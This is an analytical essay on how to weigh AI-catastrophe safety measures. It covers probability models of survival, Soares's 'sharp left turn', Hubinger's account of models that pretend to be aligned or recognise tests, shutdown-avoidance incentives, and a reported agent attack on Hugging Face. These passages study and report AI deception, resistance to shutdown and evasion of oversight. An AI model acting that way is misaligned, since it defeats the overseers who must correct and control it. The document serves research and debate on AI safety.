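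If each story has a 50 percent chance of success, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. Now suppose a measure raises oversight to 60 percent and leaves the other stories unchanged. The risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 5 percent. A ten-point improvement has lowered the total by only 1.25 points, because oversight matters only when the other three stories have failed, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. (The calculation would change if the measure tended to fail in the same conditions as other safeguards.)

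The gain also depends on which story the measure improves. *AI Survival Stories* includes an imaginary "alignment fan" whose estimates imply a total risk of 21.6 percent. Ten extra points would reduce that risk as follows.

| Story | Chance of success | Total risk if that chance rises by ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 19.2% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 18.9% |
| Alignment | 50% | 17.3% |
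| Oversight | 40% | 18.0% |

A ten-point improvement reduces the total risk most when it goes to alignment, which was already the most likely story. Raising alignment's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent removes a fifth of its failures, and therefore a fifth of the total risk. Raising the chance of a technical plateau from 10 to 20 percent removes only a ninth of its failures. Someone who sees the risk this way has a reason to support work on the most likely story and neglect the unlikely ones, as long as a ten-point improvement takes the same effort for each.

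A measure can also make one story more likely and another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They want some safety work to aim to make a ban more likely after an accident or a near miss. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does harm of its own and may not lead to a ban.

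If all four stories are at 50 percent, a measure that raises oversight to 60 percent but lowers the chance of a ban to 40 percent loses most of its benefit, leaving the total risk at 6 percent. If the chance of a ban falls to 37.5 percent, the measure has no benefit. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar conflict between restricting access to powerful models and spreading it widely. Calculations of marginal risk reduction must include effects like these.

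Cappelen and colleagues use the model to argue that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80 percent chance can get the total below 5 percent only by giving at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight works. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties make such confidence hard to defend. But because one story is enough, a critic needs to defend only one. If alignment has a 90 percent chance and the others stay at 50 percent, the risk is 1.25 percent. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, defends that story by arguing that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. They defend their challenges in a reply, beginning with the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. This dispute about one story matters more to anyone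 choosing between measures than small disagreements about all four.

### Several conditions that must all hold

By contrast, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) argues that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause ruin. Nate Soares of MIRI puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability, above 90 percent within our lifetimes. In his view, humanity needs three things to survive: a strategy for using such AI that prevents anyone from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of alignment, and organisations that function well enough internally to handle the technology safely. His estimate excludes misuse, which would be an additional risk.

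The components of a complete plan combine in the same way, since the plan needs all of them. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the leading companies would use a safe method, a 0.5 chance that researchers find one and can show that it works, and a 0.1 chance that governments stop everyone else. Each probability is conditional on the earlier components being in place. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5 percent.

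A research programme that raises the second number from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of success from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. An enforcement measure that raises the third number from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it to 9 percent, a gain five times as large. The gains differ because each measure helps only if the other two conditions hold. Research helps only if companies would use the method and governments would stop the rest, which has a 9 percent chance. Enforcement helps only if researchers have found a method and companies would use it, which has a 45 percent chance.

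If researchers were certain to find a method, the chance of success would be 0.9 × 1 × 0.1, which is also 9 percent. Solving the whole technical problem would therefore help no more than making enforcement slightly more likely when it is very unlikely to begin with.

### Why people rank the same measures differently

The two structures are easiest to compare using the same three probabilities. If 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are the chances of three routes to survival, any one of which is enough, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent. If they are the chances of three conditions that must all hold, the chance of survival is 4.5 percent. In both cases, ten extra percentage points can go to any of the three.

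| Improvement | Gain in survival if any one is enough | Gain in survival if all must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 4.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |

When any one route is enough, improving the strongest route helps most. The ranking reverses when all the conditions must hold, so improving the weakest condition helps most.

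This can explain some of the disagreement over real proposals, such as monitoring agents inside a fairly careful company and building a system to verify an international halt. Someone who expects alignment or oversight to work may rank monitoring first, because it strengthens a promising approach, and may consider a halt unlikely and unnecessary. Someone who thinks every developer must be safe may rank verification first, because further improvements at a careful company do nothing about a careless one. They might rank the proposals differently even if they agree completely about how well the monitoring works.

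The comparison assumes that a gain of ten percentage points takes the same effort everywhere, which is rarely realistic. Raising a 0.9 chance to certainty may be impossible, while raising a 0.1 chance to 0.2 may take either one good diplomat or a change in world politics. If halving the failure rate were equally hard for every route, all routes would be equally good choices, because halving any one failure rate halves the total risk. Similarly, if doubling the probability were equally hard for every necessary condition, all conditions would be equally good choices, because doubling any one probability doubles the overall chance of success. The ranking of measures therefore depends partly on how hard each improvement is to make.

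Both structures are probably partly right, since there may be several routes, each with its own conditions. A lasting ban requires governments to agree on it and then enforce it. Suppose agreement has a 40 percent chance and enforcement 50 percent, so the ban works 20 percent of the time. A technical route requires a method (50 percent) that all dangerous developers then use (60 percent), so it works 30 percent of the time. The total risk is the chance that both routes fail, which is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. Raising the chance of agreement by ten points lowers the total risk by 3.5 points. The same increase lowers it by 2.8 points for enforcement, 4.8 for finding a method and 4 for getting developers to use it. The best choice in this example is therefore to improve the chance of finding a method, which is the weaker condition of the more promising route. Choosing that condition is a better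 rule of thumb than either "back the strongest" or "fix the weakest", though large differences in cost would override it.

Cappelen and colleagues note in a preprint that the useful number for choosing a safety strategy may be the probability of doom if people follow that strategy. An overall estimate of doom already includes a guess about what people will do. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent may be assuming that companies will adopt the measure under discussion. To show how much the measure changes the risk, they have to estimate the risk both with and without it.

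### Scoring work by the odds

If survival is very unlikely, even excellent work barely changes the total risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky believed in 2022 that humanity was in this position, and proposed scoring efforts by how much they raise the log-odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their logarithm. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit to the score.

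If the chance of survival is 1 percent, the odds are 1 to 99, and doubling them gives 2 to 99, a chance of about 2 percent. If the chance is 50 percent, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, a chance of about 67 percent. An effort that doubles the odds scores one bit in either case, but it adds about one percentage point to the chance of survival in the first case and about 17 in the second.

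Scoring by log-odds makes sense when success requires many contributions. Suppose seven projects each double the odds of survival, starting from a 1 percent chance. Together they raise the chance to about 56 percent. Log-odds give all seven the same credit. In percentage points, the first project adds 1 and the last adds 17, although they did equally good work and the last would have achieved little without the others.

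Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage wishful thinking. People who can't bear a hopeless estimate may assume that something convenient but unlikely is true, and then work only on plans that depend on it. A score that counts progress even at very low probabilities gives them a reason to keep working on the situation they believe they are in. He called this attitude dying with dignity. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but finds the attitude demotivating, and so a poor way to reach that goal.

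The score doesn't show how much the chance of survival has changed, which a funder usually needs to know. It is especially misleading when people score different scenarios separately. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with a 1 percent chance of survival, or slow, with a 50 percent chance. The overall chance is 25.5 percent. An emergency measure that doubles the odds of survival in the fast case scores one bit there and raises the overall chance to 26 percent. A measure that raises survival in the slow case to 60 percent scores only 0.58 bits there, but raises the overall chance to 30.5 percent.

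The funder can avoid this mistake by combining the scenarios first. From a single starting point, log-odds and percentage points always rank measures in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. The choice of scale therefore shouldn't change which measure the funder picks, though it matters for sharing out credit and for morale.

### If the danger returns every century

So far we have treated survival as a single event, but a measure that gets people through this century may leave them facing a similar danger in the next. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examines what a reduction in risk is worth in that case. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. The model covers all extinction risks, not only those from AI.

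Let *v* be the value of one century of human existence, and let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century. The model assumes that both stay constant and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

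At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that humanity does survive this century. It has gained *v* for the century itself and has the same prospects as before, so the total is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. A measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, raises the chance of getting that far by *f* × *r*. The value of the measure is therefore

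*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 percent or from 2 percent to 1 percent. Halving a higher risk reduces the probability of catastrophe by more, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel.

If the measure removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, it is worth less when the risk is high. Removing one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20 percent per century and 0.5*v* when it is 2 percent. This is a problem for the argument that reducing the risk is astronomically important because the risk is so high.

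Thorstad tries several ways to rescue their argument. If a measure cut the risk by 10 percent in every future century, and the risk started at 20 percent, the measure would still be worth only five-ninths of a century. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable helps more. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk alone is then worth half a century if value grows steadily and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time.

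These numbers are small only compared with the claim Thorstad is disputing. A tenth of a century of human existence matters to billions of people, and he accepts that reducing existential risk could still be quite valuable. A measure against AI catastrophe could therefore still be worthwhile, but his result means that its supporters can't multiply a small reduction in risk by millions of years of future life without explaining why humanity would last that long.

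The usual explanation is that the danger is temporary. EA Forum's *Time of perils* describes the hypothesis that the present is a period of unusually high risk. Carl Shulman, whom it quotes, thinks the risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. If so, surviving this period makes a very long future possible, and a small increase in the chance of surviving it could be worth a great deal.

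Thorstad shows that this reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He supposes that the risk is 20 percent per century during the dangerous period and that a measure cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the measure is worth 16 centuries. If the risk falls only to 1 percent, the measure is worth 1.6 centuries. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent but only after 50 centuries, the measure is worth about 0.1 of a century, the same as in the simple model.

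He compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, the person should do almost anything to reduce it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die before it ends, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Whether the conditions hold is an empirical question. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, economic growth or settling other planets would reduce the risk far enough or soon enough. A colony on Mars would help against an asteroid, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage every other risk. This is a large omission for measures against AI catastrophe, because many people who fear superintelligence also expect a safe one to solve the other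 risks.

Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that AI would bring such lasting safety. They expect people to build on each safe system to make a more powerful one, so that new dangers keep appearing before safeguards catch up. Even a risk of 0.1 percent a year would then accumulate to almost 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years.

Still, the hypothesis can change the answer even if it is improbable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent per century, and a 90 percent chance that the simple model holds. A measure that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, or 17 times what the simple model alone implies. Anyone who relies on Thorstad's low figure therefore has to be quite sure that the danger will last.

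### Guesses and long lists

All these calculations turn guesses into totals, and multiplying makes differences between guesses larger. In *AI Survival Stories*, a pessimist who gives each story a 10 percent chance arrives at a 66 percent risk of destruction, while a strong optimist who gives each story 90 percent arrives at 0.01 percent. Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561. Even a person who says only that each story has between a 5 and a 25 percent chance is left with a total anywhere from 32 to 81 percent. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24 percent, but 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is about 0.32.)

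The relative effect of a measure is sometimes easier to estimate. If the chance that oversight works rises from 50 to 60 percent, the risk falls by a fifth, whatever the chances of the other stories, provided that the measure doesn't change them. The pessimist and the optimist could agree on that fraction if they agreed about oversight. Similarly, if every condition must hold, doubling the chance of one doubles the chance of success. A funder may therefore be able to choose between two measures without knowing the total risk, but it needs the total to decide whether either is worth the money.

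How someone divides up the problem can also determine the answer. Ten conditions with a 0.8 chance each give an 11 percent chance of success, while twenty give about 1 percent. A determined pessimist can always find another condition that sounds reasonable, and an optimist can do the same with ways to survive. Adding a fifth way to survive with a 20 percent chance to four at 50 percent lowers the risk from 6.25 to 5 percent, as much as the improvement in oversight did.

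Long lists of conditions mislead mostly because people forget that each probability should assume that the earlier conditions hold. If the major powers have agreed to a halt, they probably also take the danger seriously, pay for inspectors and punish cheating. Ten conditions that each have a 0.8 chance give about an 11 percent chance of success if they are treated as independent. The chance rises to about 50 percent if each condition after the first has a 0.95 chance once the earlier ones hold.

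Splitting a single condition can have the same effect. Someone might put the chance that a company will use a safe method at 0.7. If they split this into approval by its leaders, work by its engineers, patience from its investors and loyalty from the next chief executive, and give each a 0.8 chance, the product is only 0.41, even though nothing about the company has changed. Estimating the whole condition directly as well provides a check, and the separate probabilities are worth revisiting if the two answers are far apart.

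## Whether a useful measure must address the hardest part of alignment

When success requires several conditions to hold, making most of them more likely does little good if one remains very unlikely. Nate Soares thinks alignment research is in roughly this position. He believes almost every current plan will fail because of one technical problem that very few people are working on. If he is right, a measure that ignores this problem may do much less good than it appears to.

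In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares judges each research proposal by asking whether it would solve the central problem if it "succeeded by its own lights", meaning that its supporters achieved everything they set out to achieve. The answer depends on what the proposal aims at, not on its odds of success.

### The problem behind the test

The central problem, or hardest part, of alignment is keeping a system aligned when its abilities grow beyond the range in which its developers trained and tested it. Soares's post *A central AI alignment problem* explains why he expects this to be difficult.

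He thinks that some company will eventually build an AI that can master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained for its most impressive feats. He points to humans, who reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls the point at which a system starts to work well far outside its training a "sharp left turn". This could happen through recursive self-improvement but doesn't have to, since humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

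Abilities spread to new fields because accurate reasoning works in all of them. A system that learns to notice its mistakes in one field can use the same habit in another, since errors cause failures there too. Goals aren't corrected in this way, because accurate reasoning is equally useful for almost any goal. For example, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, which they did because they felt hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand what evolution had selected them for, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

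New abilities can also undo good behaviour that developers have already trained into a system. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. A weak system may never make this inference, but a stronger one probably will, and its training to accept shutdown then conflicts with its other goals.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in video games. The systems learn to leave a game when certain characters tell them to, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. The company concludes that alignment was easy. But a system that can't yet see why it might resist shutdown will accept shutdown even if its good behaviour won't last, so passing these tests is very little evidence that the behaviour will last.

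Passing a test is weak evidence that a system will stay aligned as its abilities grow if systems that won't stay aligned pass almost as often. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 50 percent chance of staying aligned, and that systems that will stay aligned pass 99 percent of the time. If systems that won't stay aligned pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance from 50 to 91 percent. If they pass 95 percent of the time, a pass raises it only to 51 percent.

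One critic of the comparison with evolution argues that human learning is a better guide to how training shapes an AI's values, because evolution shaped people's capacity to learn and their sense of reward, while each person's goals formed during their own life. Another objection is that each correction during training can improve a system's abilities and its goals together. Soares answers that many of the gains in ability will come from outside training, much as people owe most of what they can do to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes.

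The dispute is therefore partly about how future AI will learn. Developers will have many chances to correct its goals if they keep teaching it through training they control, but fewer if it learns mostly by working on its own for long periods. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also considers the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision AI systems will have, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

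### Three proposals under the test

Soares argues that truthful AI fails as a solution. As he presents the idea, which he associates with Owen Cotton-Barratt, developers would train AI systems to be truthful and could then ask them whether they were plotting to deceive anyone. But the systems would have to stay truthful after their abilities generalized, and Soares sees no explanation of why truthfulness would last better than any other trait.

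He compares the task to building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI pursuing even that goal, even though diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Truthfulness is much harder to define, because it depends on what the listener comes to believe and on which omissions count as misleading. Anyone who could build a reliably truthful superintelligence would already have solved the central problem.

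Cotton-Barratt replied that truthful AI was never meant to solve the hardest part of alignment. He hoped that institutions promoting truthful AI would leave society better able to handle hard challenges, and that the topic would attract talented people to questions that overlap with alignment. He also said he couldn't see the hard part clearly, and feared that tackling it too early would produce work that missed the point. His proposal fails the test because it had a different aim, not because it was a misguided attempt at the central problem.

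Research on natural abstractions passes this test because, if it succeeded, it would help with a system whose abilities had already generalized. John Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will arrive at similar ones. If so, researchers who understood the common structure of these concepts might be able to find them inside an unfamiliar AI and direct the AI towards one of them. Soares doubts that the idea is correct in the way the project needs, and doesn't expect the project to succeed.

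Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, is harder to classify. Soares wants much more of it, but he thinks it would solve the central problem only if three things he doubts were true: the tools still worked on difficult concepts after a sharp left turn, the AI happened to be unusually easy to direct, and researchers understood it well enough to direct it. He expects interpretability to make other plans more effective, so someone still has to come up with another plan.

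### What failing the test means

Soares thinks work can be worthwhile without addressing the central problem. He considers solving that problem necessary but not sufficient, and he endorses work on other real problems. He also admits that his post consists mostly of imaginary conversations with other researchers, and that he has probably distorted their views. One critic said he should have quoted their published work.

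The worldwide halt that Soares now supports would also fail his test. Stopping AI development doesn't show anyone how to align a superintelligence, though it might let people reach the hard problem better prepared. In 2022 he thought global coordination of this kind was unachievable, but still said a sufficiently good version would be a way to win. So by Soares's own standards, a measure can fail the test and still be among the most valuable available.

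The test is more useful for checking how a whole field divides its effort. Soares counted about three approaches supported by MIRI, his own organisation, that attacked part of the central problem, and one or two others that might help if they succeeded wildly. At least nine others assumed the problem away or tried to avoid facing it. He would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent attempts, even if he doubted every one. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one success, compared with about 8 percent for four attempts.

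How much the test matters for a single project depends on how likely the central problem is to be real. Suppose a team can either work on that problem or improve ordinary safety training. Working on the problem raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points if the problem is real, and otherwise has no effect. Better training raises it by 1 point, but only if the problem isn't real. The team should then work on the problem if it is more than one-third likely to be real.

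One of the researchers Soares portrayed gave Soares's view a probability of about 20 percent. At that probability, the attack is worth 0.4 points on average and better training is worth 0.8. At 90 percent, the attack is worth 1.8 points and better training only 0.1. People holding these two probabilities could both accept the test and still choose different projects. Soares's main complaint is that hardly anyone is attempting the attack. If he is right, it may deserve more than 2 points.

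Three months before Soares's post, Adam Shimi, then at the alignment start-up Conjecture, defended flawed proposals in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He wrote that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal but wanted more work on many of them. He cites Copernicus's model of the solar system, which at first predicted observations less well than the one it replaced, and computational complexity, where researchers have learned more by studying why their problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. Shimi took the idea of a productive mistake from a description of the mathematician Yutaka Taniyama, who made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction", and helped to formulate a conjecture that later led to the proof of Fermat's last theorem.

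Shimi applies this to some of the proposals Soares judged. He isn't sure that natural abstractions is correct, for example, but he thinks it has given researchers a better way to think about why human values are so easy to get slightly wrong.

His readers raised some good objections. Histories of science record the bad ideas that led to progress, but most bad ideas probably didn't. Many of the successful ones also solved a different problem from the one their inventors had in mind, whereas alignment researchers have to solve alignment itself. And some problems have no solution, as mathematicians found when they looked for a general formula for fifth-degree equations, and researchers who assume alignment can be solved might never check whether it can.

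Shimi and Soares disagree less than their titles suggest. Shimi says the researchers he praises all understand the basic difficulties of alignment, so he isn't defending every project labeled alignment research. Soares gives researchers credit for attempts he expects to fail. Shimi's argument is still a good reason not to cancel a project merely because it wouldn't solve the central problem, since others may learn from its failure what a solution needs.

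### The point of no return

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the answers published with it online, Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader argument that applies to safety testing and monitoring as well as research. They say that at some point an AI will be too powerful for people to correct their mistakes with it. Methods that researchers have checked on weaker systems may fail on the first system beyond that point. So an AI that seems mostly aligned beforehand would not necessarily produce a mostly good outcome.

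The argument doesn't require perfect alignment. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, one of the online answers, says that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error and still get excellent results. Soares calls the search for provable safety "silly" and is willing to call an AI safe if it has less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Großmann's point that nobody can guarantee alignment therefore does little to weaken the argument.

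#### Errors that nobody can correct

Some researchers doubt that developers will ever face a single critical attempt. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he writes that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. His reasons are that new models need enormous capital, that they improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress so far has been extremely smooth. He concludes that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, similarly says the company can improve its safeguards gradually along with its models.

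*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* describes how this might continue beyond human level. People could align an AI that is only slightly smarter than they are, then use it to help align the next one, and so on. If each step works, nobody has to align a system far beyond their ability to check.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their concern doesn't depend on fast progress or on sudden jumps in ability. They think such jumps will probably happen as AI crosses certain thresholds, but they call this a guess. The catastrophe in the book's fictional story comes from AIs not far beyond human level. Even if AI improves slowly, people can pass the point where they could still take back control, and they may not notice when they do.

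Gradual progress makes test results more informative, because when each model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, the last system that people can safely test is more like the first one that could escape their control. But however small the step, the later system can actually take control, unlike the earlier one. A test can imitate that opportunity, but a capable system may recognise the imitation. Barnett's chain, in which each AI helps to align its successor, also depends on every step, since a misaligned AI could pass on its own goals.

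#### Methods that stop working

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed with Soares most strongly over the claim that methods will fail after the point of no return. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was working on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to train a "reporter" that reveals what a model knows, including what it wouldn't otherwise disclose. Soares objected that the reporter might no longer be able to interpret the model once the model's abilities spread. If the reporter's abilities spread too, developers would need a way to keep it honest.

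Christiano replied that this was too vague to help judge the proposal. When ARC tests an idea, its researchers list particular ways an AI could become capable far outside its training. For example, it might have an accurate model of cause and effect, reason through longer chains of logic, or keep learning by trial and error after release. They then look for a case in which the AI's abilities still work in the new situation but the alignment method doesn't. Christiano had also considered gains that don't come directly from training, such as an AI that searches for better ways to think. He found real problems there, but none seemed fatal.

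He also pointed out that existing proposals fail for reasons researchers can describe. Nobody had shown him a proposal that avoided all of those problems but failed because of a sharp left turn.

Another researcher answered that describing the problem precisely may be the hard part. If so, researchers who work only on what they can already describe will keep missing it. He thought that when many proposals run into similar trouble, people should take the pattern seriously before they can state it exactly. He also worried that Christiano's approach would overlook dangers nobody had thought of yet. Christiano agreed about looking for patterns but didn't see one here. He compared the worry about unknown dangers to telling a cryptographer not to bother fixing a known way of intercepting messages, though he admitted the comparison was unfair. He thought people who are good at security spend most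 of their time on specific risks.

Christiano's objection makes Soares's test hard to apply, though it doesn't show that Soares is wrong, since a danger can be real before anyone can describe it well. Two people can agree that a proposal must survive a sharp left turn and still disagree about whether it would, because neither can say exactly what it would have to survive. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger had to ask him why natural abstractions passed when Drexler's proposal for a language in which limited AI systems could communicate with each other did not. Soares gave the sensible answer that Drexler hoped to avoid systems that had taken a sharp left turn, while Wentworth hoped to understand them. But a funder couldn't easily have predicted that verdict from the test alone.

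#### Mostly aligned and mostly good

Methods that carry over only in part might still be enough. An AI that cared about people just a little might spare them, since it could leave them a small share of the universe and keep almost all of it. One critic of Soares notes that humans, our only example of a smart species, devote more than a millionth of their concern to kindness. He finds it odd to be confident that AI would have a million times less kindness.

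Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could behave well 95 percent of the time now for many reasons that wouldn't lead to a good future. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. People are fond of dogs, for instance, but have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. A powerful AI with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people might keep them alive in conditions nobody would choose.

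The critic's argument is stronger against the risk of extinction than against the risk of losing control. An AI that cares about people only slightly might keep them alive, but it probably wouldn't leave them in charge. Loss of control also counts as catastrophic, so such an AI would still be a very poor result.

### Models that behave better

AI has become much more capable since 2022, and its behaviour has improved in many ways. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak (2026) reports that more capable models tend to score better on several measures of alignment, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. He thinks the improvement is too slow, because people are also using AI where mistakes do more harm. Models can still be dishonest, misbehave when given inputs designed to cause it, and exploit flaws in how their work is scored. He rejects the idea that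 they are now aligned well enough for developers to leave the remaining alignment research to them.

Barak's most encouraging claim, made in March 2026, is that developers have arguably passed the point where they could rely on human supervision alone, and alignment has continued to improve. He says developers can use models to monitor other models because they haven't seen much scheming or cooperation against people. His claim is less reassuring after the attack on Hugging Face in July, in which one agent gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue.

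Four years earlier, Soares had predicted that systems would improve on various measures of alignment before a sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. If his critics expected this improvement too, it can't do much to settle their disagreement. Barak worries that safety is improving too slowly for the stakes, while Soares worries that today's improvements won't last. A company could satisfy Barak by making its models much more reliable without addressing Soares's concern.

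Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between the idealised values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and those of an average person. But he thinks that developers have met only the easy versions of the main problems. People can still check what models do by reading a record of it, and when this is hard, it is usually only because the record is long. Models that misbehave often write down their bad reasoning, and researchers can provoke misbehaviour with invented scenarios.

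This partly explains why Hubinger and Barak disagree about supervision. Barak's models may do too much for people to check everything, but Hubinger is concerned with future work that people couldn't check even with plenty of time. If models behave safely when there is too much work to check, that is only modest evidence that they will behave safely when people can't check the work however long they have.

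In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways that training could make a model misaligned and estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem. His essay compares those estimates with what he had seen since.

| Source of misalignment | Chance given in early 2024 | View in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
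| Training on long tasks in the world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Hardly tested, and the most worrying |

Hubinger explains why misaligned characters could become harder to detect. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including AI villains from fiction. A weak model can't convincingly imitate a superintelligence, so training favours simpler characters. A stronger model can act on its own prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave, and if that character is misaligned, it may be much better at hiding its misalignment.

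He is more worried about long tasks, such as running a company. Money and influence often help with such tasks, so training may reward an AI for seeking power. With enough of this training, the AI may develop long-term goals of its own and pretend to be aligned to protect them. Training that rewards only results would then not tend to correct those goals.

This account is closer to what Christiano asked for, because it names a kind of training and explains how alignment could fail under it. It also lets researchers act before the failure occurs, by testing training methods on model organisms and using the results to predict what will happen when they can no longer check. Hubinger also favours interpretability, since a more capable model may get better at behaving well in a test without necessarily learning to avoid thinking about the test.

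Hubinger supports using AI to do alignment research but wants people to work on the hard problems now. Someone first has to align the AI that does the research, which may require solving some of those problems. People who haven't studied them also won't know exactly what to ask the AI to do or how to judge its work, and the AI may not have much time to finish.

### What would change their minds

Soares says that a better technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his expectation of a sharp left turn. He might also change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without one, but he can't name those levels and only hopes to recognise them. Unless they are specified, nobody can tell whether progress since 2022 should already count against his view. He admits that people who doubt him will probably keep doubting until it is too late, because he thinks most of the available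 warning signs have already appeared.

Christiano asked for a specific way an AI might think that would defeat ARC's methods, or a good argument that the unknown cases are much worse than the known ones. Barak considers scheming the main thing to watch. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, so if they began to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment. Hubinger has already lowered one of his estimates because larger models trained to predict text did not become misaligned on their own. He would presumably lower his highest estimate if companies trained models extensively on long tasks and researchers who looked inside them found no hidden pursuit of power.

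A safeguard that works well on one model but fails suddenly on a slightly more capable successor should worry those who rely on gradual progress. If safeguards instead keep working across many such steps, including on tasks where people can't check the answers themselves, Soares's position becomes harder to defend. To learn which is happening, developers would have to run the same tests on each new model and publish the failures. They would also need a way to detect a model that passes only because it behaves differently during tests.

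## Whether several imperfect safeguards add up

A developer who can't be sure that any one safeguard will keep working can combine several, so that one can hold where another fails. This is called layered protection, or defence in depth. Most safety measures that AI companies use today are layers of this kind, so their value depends on how often they fail together.

### From hospitals to AI companies

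The usual picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in complex systems such as hospitals. He compared each barrier between a hazard and its victims to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every barrier has holes, whether it is an alarm, a nurse who checks a dose or a rule about who can prescribe it. Harm normally occurs only when the holes in all the slices line up.

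Some holes are active failures, Reason's term for mistakes by the people doing the work. Others are latent failures, which *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* traces to poor management decisions and flawed design. A latent failure can open holes in several slices at once. For example, if a hospital has too few staff, the nurse who should check the dose and the doctor who should check the nurse may both be in a hurry.

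*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 survey, applied Reason's model to AI developers, with layers that include safety culture, information security and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares layered protection to the use of vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection, none of which is fully effective alone. An AI company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter requests and answers, and monitor how people use the model. Other layers lie outside the company, such as controls on laboratory reagents, which could stop someone who already has instructions for a biological weapon.

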